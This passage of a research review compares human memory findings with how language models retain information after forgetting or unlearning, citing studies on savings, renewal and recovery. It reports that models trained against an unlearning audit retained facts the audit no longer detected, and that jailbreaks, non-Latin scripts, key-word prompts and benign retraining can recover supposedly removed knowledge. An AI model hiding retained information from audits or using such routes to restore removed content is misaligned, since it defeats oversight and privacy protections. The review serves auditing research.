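An engineer who had never read any psychology would therefore look in most of the same places. The best evidence on whether the architecture is enough comes from Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, which draws on research with animals. In conditioning, an animal learns that a cue, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food. According to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard theory from 1972, it learns in proportion to its surprise:

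change in association = learning rate × cue × (outcome − predicted outcome)

Qiao shows that the delta rule is the same equation, with the key as the cue and the value as the outcome. This makes it possible to calculate what should happen when a cue is paired first with one outcome and then with another. After p₁ pairings with the old outcome and p₂ with the new one, the share of the old association that remains is

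delta rule: (1 − β)^p₂

softmax attention: p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

With eight pairings of each kind and β = 0.3, the delta rule leaves about 6% of the old association and softmax attention leaves 50%. Qiao then trained small one-layer models on a general association task and tested them with five pairings of each kind. The delta-rule models kept 6.5% of the old association and the softmax models kept 67.6%, which is the order expected from their architectures.

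The equations' predictions failed on a second test, extinction, in which the cue keeps appearing without the outcome until the animal stops responding. The equations predicted that the delta rule would lose 97% of the response and softmax attention 50%, but the trained delta-rule models lost only 13.9% and the softmax models lost 94.2%. Training determines how much a model uses the routes for information that its architecture provides, so an engineer can't work out from the architecture alone how much a trained model will retain.

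A third test came from psychology, though the models' architecture explains the result. Animals that learn to respond to a cue in one place and stop responding in another often start again when they return to the first place, which psychologists call renewal. Qiao used different tokens to represent the two places. When the original token came back, the response of the softmax models rose by 38.8% with one layer and 43.8% with two, beyond what the token itself added. Of the 21 models with error-correcting rules, 18 showed no renewal. The softmax models had lost almost all of their response in the extinction test, but every original pairing was still in their context. Someone who checked only whether the response had stopped would have concluded that these models had forgotten the most.

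### Why working memory is an imperfect guide

Human working memory has to hold information that is no longer in view, whereas a model can attend to the whole text again at every step. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, therefore argue that the N-back task doesn't measure working memory in models. They designed tests in which the necessary information was never in the text. In one, they asked a model to think of a number from one to ten and included a prewritten reply saying that it had. They then asked whether it was thinking of each number, 200 times per number, starting from the same prompt every time. If a model had chosen a number and answered honestly, its rates of saying "yes" to the ten numbers should have added up to one. Seven of the 17 models never said "yes", and the totals for most of the others were far from one.

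Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.98, but that isn't good evidence that it had chosen a number, because a model that answered "yes" at random a tenth of the time would get the same score.

In another test, GPT-4o had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects. It contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. It still contradicted itself in 158 games when every question named the object it was supposed to be imagining, so most of these contradictions can't have come from failing to hold a hidden object in mind. The tests, which used models from 2025 or earlier, don't prove that models lack working memory. But people remove outdated items to make room for new ones, and a model that can still access the whole text has less need to do so.

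In people, new associations usually interfere with old ones more than old ones interfere with new ones. Chattaraj and Raj found the reverse in the models they tested. An overseer who relied on the human pattern would therefore underestimate how often old values return after an update.

### Unlearning is closer to long-term memory

These differences matter less for unlearning. A model can't look back at its training data, and what it learned there affects every conversation. The closer human parallel is long-term memory, which Lewis-Peacock and colleagues distinguish from working memory because a person can remove an item from one and keep it in the other.

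Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that people forget mainly because they can't retrieve a memory, not because it is gone. In one series of experiments they cite, people who had studied several lists had to recall the one before the latest. Their success depended on the length of the list they were recalling and not on the length of the newer one, which suggests that the newer list hadn't pushed out the older. Gershman and colleagues make a similar argument about networks. The weights of a linear layer after training can be written as

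W = W₀ + Σ xₙᵀeₙ

where W₀ is the starting weights, xₙ is the input at training step n and eₙ is the error signal at that step. They conclude that the layer retains information about every training input, although access to it may be lost. But the equation doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the separate terms from their total. If unlearning adds the exact opposite of an earlier term, the two cancel and W contains no trace of either.

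Three findings about long-term memory give auditors more to work with: savings in relearning, recovery after extinction, and the difference between availability and accessibility.

#### Savings in relearning

In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time. This faster relearning, called savings, can reveal a memory that recall and recognition tests miss.

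*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) tests Qwen2.5-1.5B for savings using invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". One version of the model first learned the fact. A control version saw the same name and the same answer, but never together. A third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All three versions then trained on a stream of new facts, which made them partly forget the earlier ones. Finally, Zhou taught each version the correct fact.

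The version that had learned the fact before relearned it faster than the control, with about 18% less training than a completely new fact required. The version with the wrong answer had no advantage over the control, so the benefit came from having learned that particular pairing, not from practice with the question. A binding can therefore survive in the weights after the model's answers have got much worse, which again goes against the first prediction. However, the reduction in training was less than one step, the model had only partly forgotten the facts, and Zhou studied ordinary forgetting rather than unlearning.

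One study used findings about people to decide where to look for retained information in models. Children adopted into another country often lose their first language completely. As adults, Korean-born adoptees in Sweden relearned the sounds of Korean faster than other Swedes, but did worse than non-adopted Swedish speakers at judging Korean grammar. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) reproduced the adoptees' change of language in speech recognition models. They trained each model on English, French or German, then abruptly switched it to another of the three. Accuracy on the first language soon fell to 25.9%, about the same as on shuffled audio.

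The models nevertheless relearned the first language in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had first been trained on a different language. The traces were mainly in the first four of the encoder's 12 layers, which process sound before the model identifies speech sounds. Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between models, and exchanging these four reduced the advantage most.

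This is the best case for using human findings as a guide, because the adoptees' advantage with sounds pointed to the right layers. But Plantinga and colleagues conclude that the human effect may come from the way any layered system learns, since later layers depend on earlier ones and make them harder to change. If so, an engineer could have predicted those layers without studying adoptees. The finding also may not apply to unlearning, because deliberately removing a fact changes the weights differently from switching the training language.

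For unlearning itself, the best forecasts so far come from measuring the network. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author and kept those where the model didn't give the name. They then translated activations from the middle and later layers into words, using an estimate of how the remaining layers would transform them. If part of the name was among the top ten words, they counted the author as accessible. The score compares the share of accessible authors, A, in three models:

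score = (A_unlearned − A_retrained) / (A_original − A_retrained)

A score of 0 matches a model trained without the authors, and 1 matches the model before unlearning. The median was 0.69.

Song and colleagues then retrained some of these models on a subset of the forgotten authors and tested whether facts about the others came back. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70) and recovered more (0.35). Among models that had passed a behavioural test of forgetting, the correlation between score and amount recovered was only 0.18. The score also did not predict which facts would return, with an accuracy of 0.504, where 0.5 is chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, and that retraining on a few reopens it for others.

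Training models to lower the score reduced it from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned rose from 28% to 39%. The models had learned to retain the information without the test detecting it. Developers therefore cannot rely on an audit once they have used it as a training target, whether the idea for it came from psychology or engineering.

#### Recovery after extinction

Gershman and colleagues note that an extinguished response can return by itself after a delay, or after a single reminder of the outcome. Unlearned models show similar effects. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on harmless text can bring forgotten content back, and that text with a similar sentence structure does this better than text on the same topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, text on the same topic restored nothing, while text with a similar structure restored the forgotten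 keywords within a few updates. Research on extinction suggests that a reminder can work, but it doesn't explain why sentence structure matters more than topic.

The language of a question can act like the place in a renewal experiment. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned facts in English passed the test for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed when the same questions were written in Hindi's own script. An auditor who knew about renewal would think to test in new contexts, but so would an engineer who knew that the two scripts use different tokens.

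#### Availability and accessibility

Auditors can also test a range of cues, since Tulving and Pearlstone's distinction between available and accessible memories implies that the right cue can make an available memory accessible again. *Temporarily Unavailable* (2019) points out that inhibition weakens a memory regardless of the cue, and that the memory may later recover. An auditor who tries only a few cues could confuse an inhibited memory with one that only needs the right cue.

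Cues can recover knowledge that a model has supposedly forgotten. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising key words in the prompt recovered about twice as much of this knowledge as sampling from the model's possible answers, without any change to the weights. But in one test from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), special prompts, jailbreaks and reduced numerical precision all failed to restore what Yi-6B had unlearned, while further training restored it. To show that Yi-6B was relearning the material and not learning it for the first time, an auditor would need to compare it with a model that had never seen the material.

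First-letter hints would be a simple addition to these tests. Xia and colleagues used them on words that ordinary models failed to produce, not on unlearned knowledge. The hints almost never led the models to produce invented words, which the models couldn't have stored. Multiple-choice questions are less reliable. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right answer with a wrong one that fitted the definition, the models chose the replacement 28–41% of the time, so choosing a plausible option is weak evidence that a model has stored it.

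Other papers borrow the vocabulary of memory research without testing its predictions. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) compares its method to people suppressing memories and being told to forget, but only as an analogy. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) distinguishes "short-term" from "long-term" forgetting by how a model recovers, whereas psychologists use these terms for how long people keep a memory.

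### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could use grouping to test whether the human findings help predict where models retain information. For example, a prompt could list the favourite foods of six people, three on a red team and three on a blue team. After the model has processed the prompt, software would delete three of the facts from the cache. Researchers would vary where the deleted facts appear in the prompt and whether they all belong to one team.

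The architecture predicts that position will matter, because only later facts can pick up traces of earlier ones. We can count the pairs in which a remaining fact comes after a deleted one:

| Deleted facts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| First, second and third | 9 |
| First, third and fifth | 6 |
| Second, fourth and sixth | 3 |
| Fourth, fifth and sixth | 0 |

The remaining facts should contain the most traces in the first case and none in the last. The amounts would also depend on distance and on how much attention each fact receives. The architecture gives no reason to expect the teams to matter, but the human findings predict that a whole team will be easier to remove than a mixture, wherever its members are in the list.

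To keep the comparison fair, researchers would delete the same positions in both conditions and change only the team labels. They would choose the foods at random, train a probe to read the deleted foods from the cached states of the remaining facts, and test the model's recall of those remaining facts. They would compare the results with those from a cache recomputed without the deleted facts but with the original position numbers.

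If only position matters, the architecture is enough to predict where traces remain. If removing a whole team leaves fewer traces, the research on people will have predicted an effect that the architecture did not. Part of the reason might be that members of a team attend more to one another, which researchers could check by measuring attention. That would help explain the effect, but only after the research on people had given them a reason to look for it.

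A second version could test unlearning by adapting Zhou's method. Researchers would teach a model invented facts, unlearn them, and then retrain one copy on the original name-answer pairs and another on the same names and answers paired differently. If unlearning removes the bindings between names and answers but leaves the contents, as people seem to do in working memory, both copies should learn equally fast. If the bindings survive, the copy retrained on the original pairs should learn faster. Training models that had never seen the pairs would show how quickly each set can be learned from scratch, and exchanging layers, as Plantinga and colleagues did, could show which layers produce any advantage.

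No study has yet run either experiment, or directly tested a prediction from human removal against one from the architecture of a language model.
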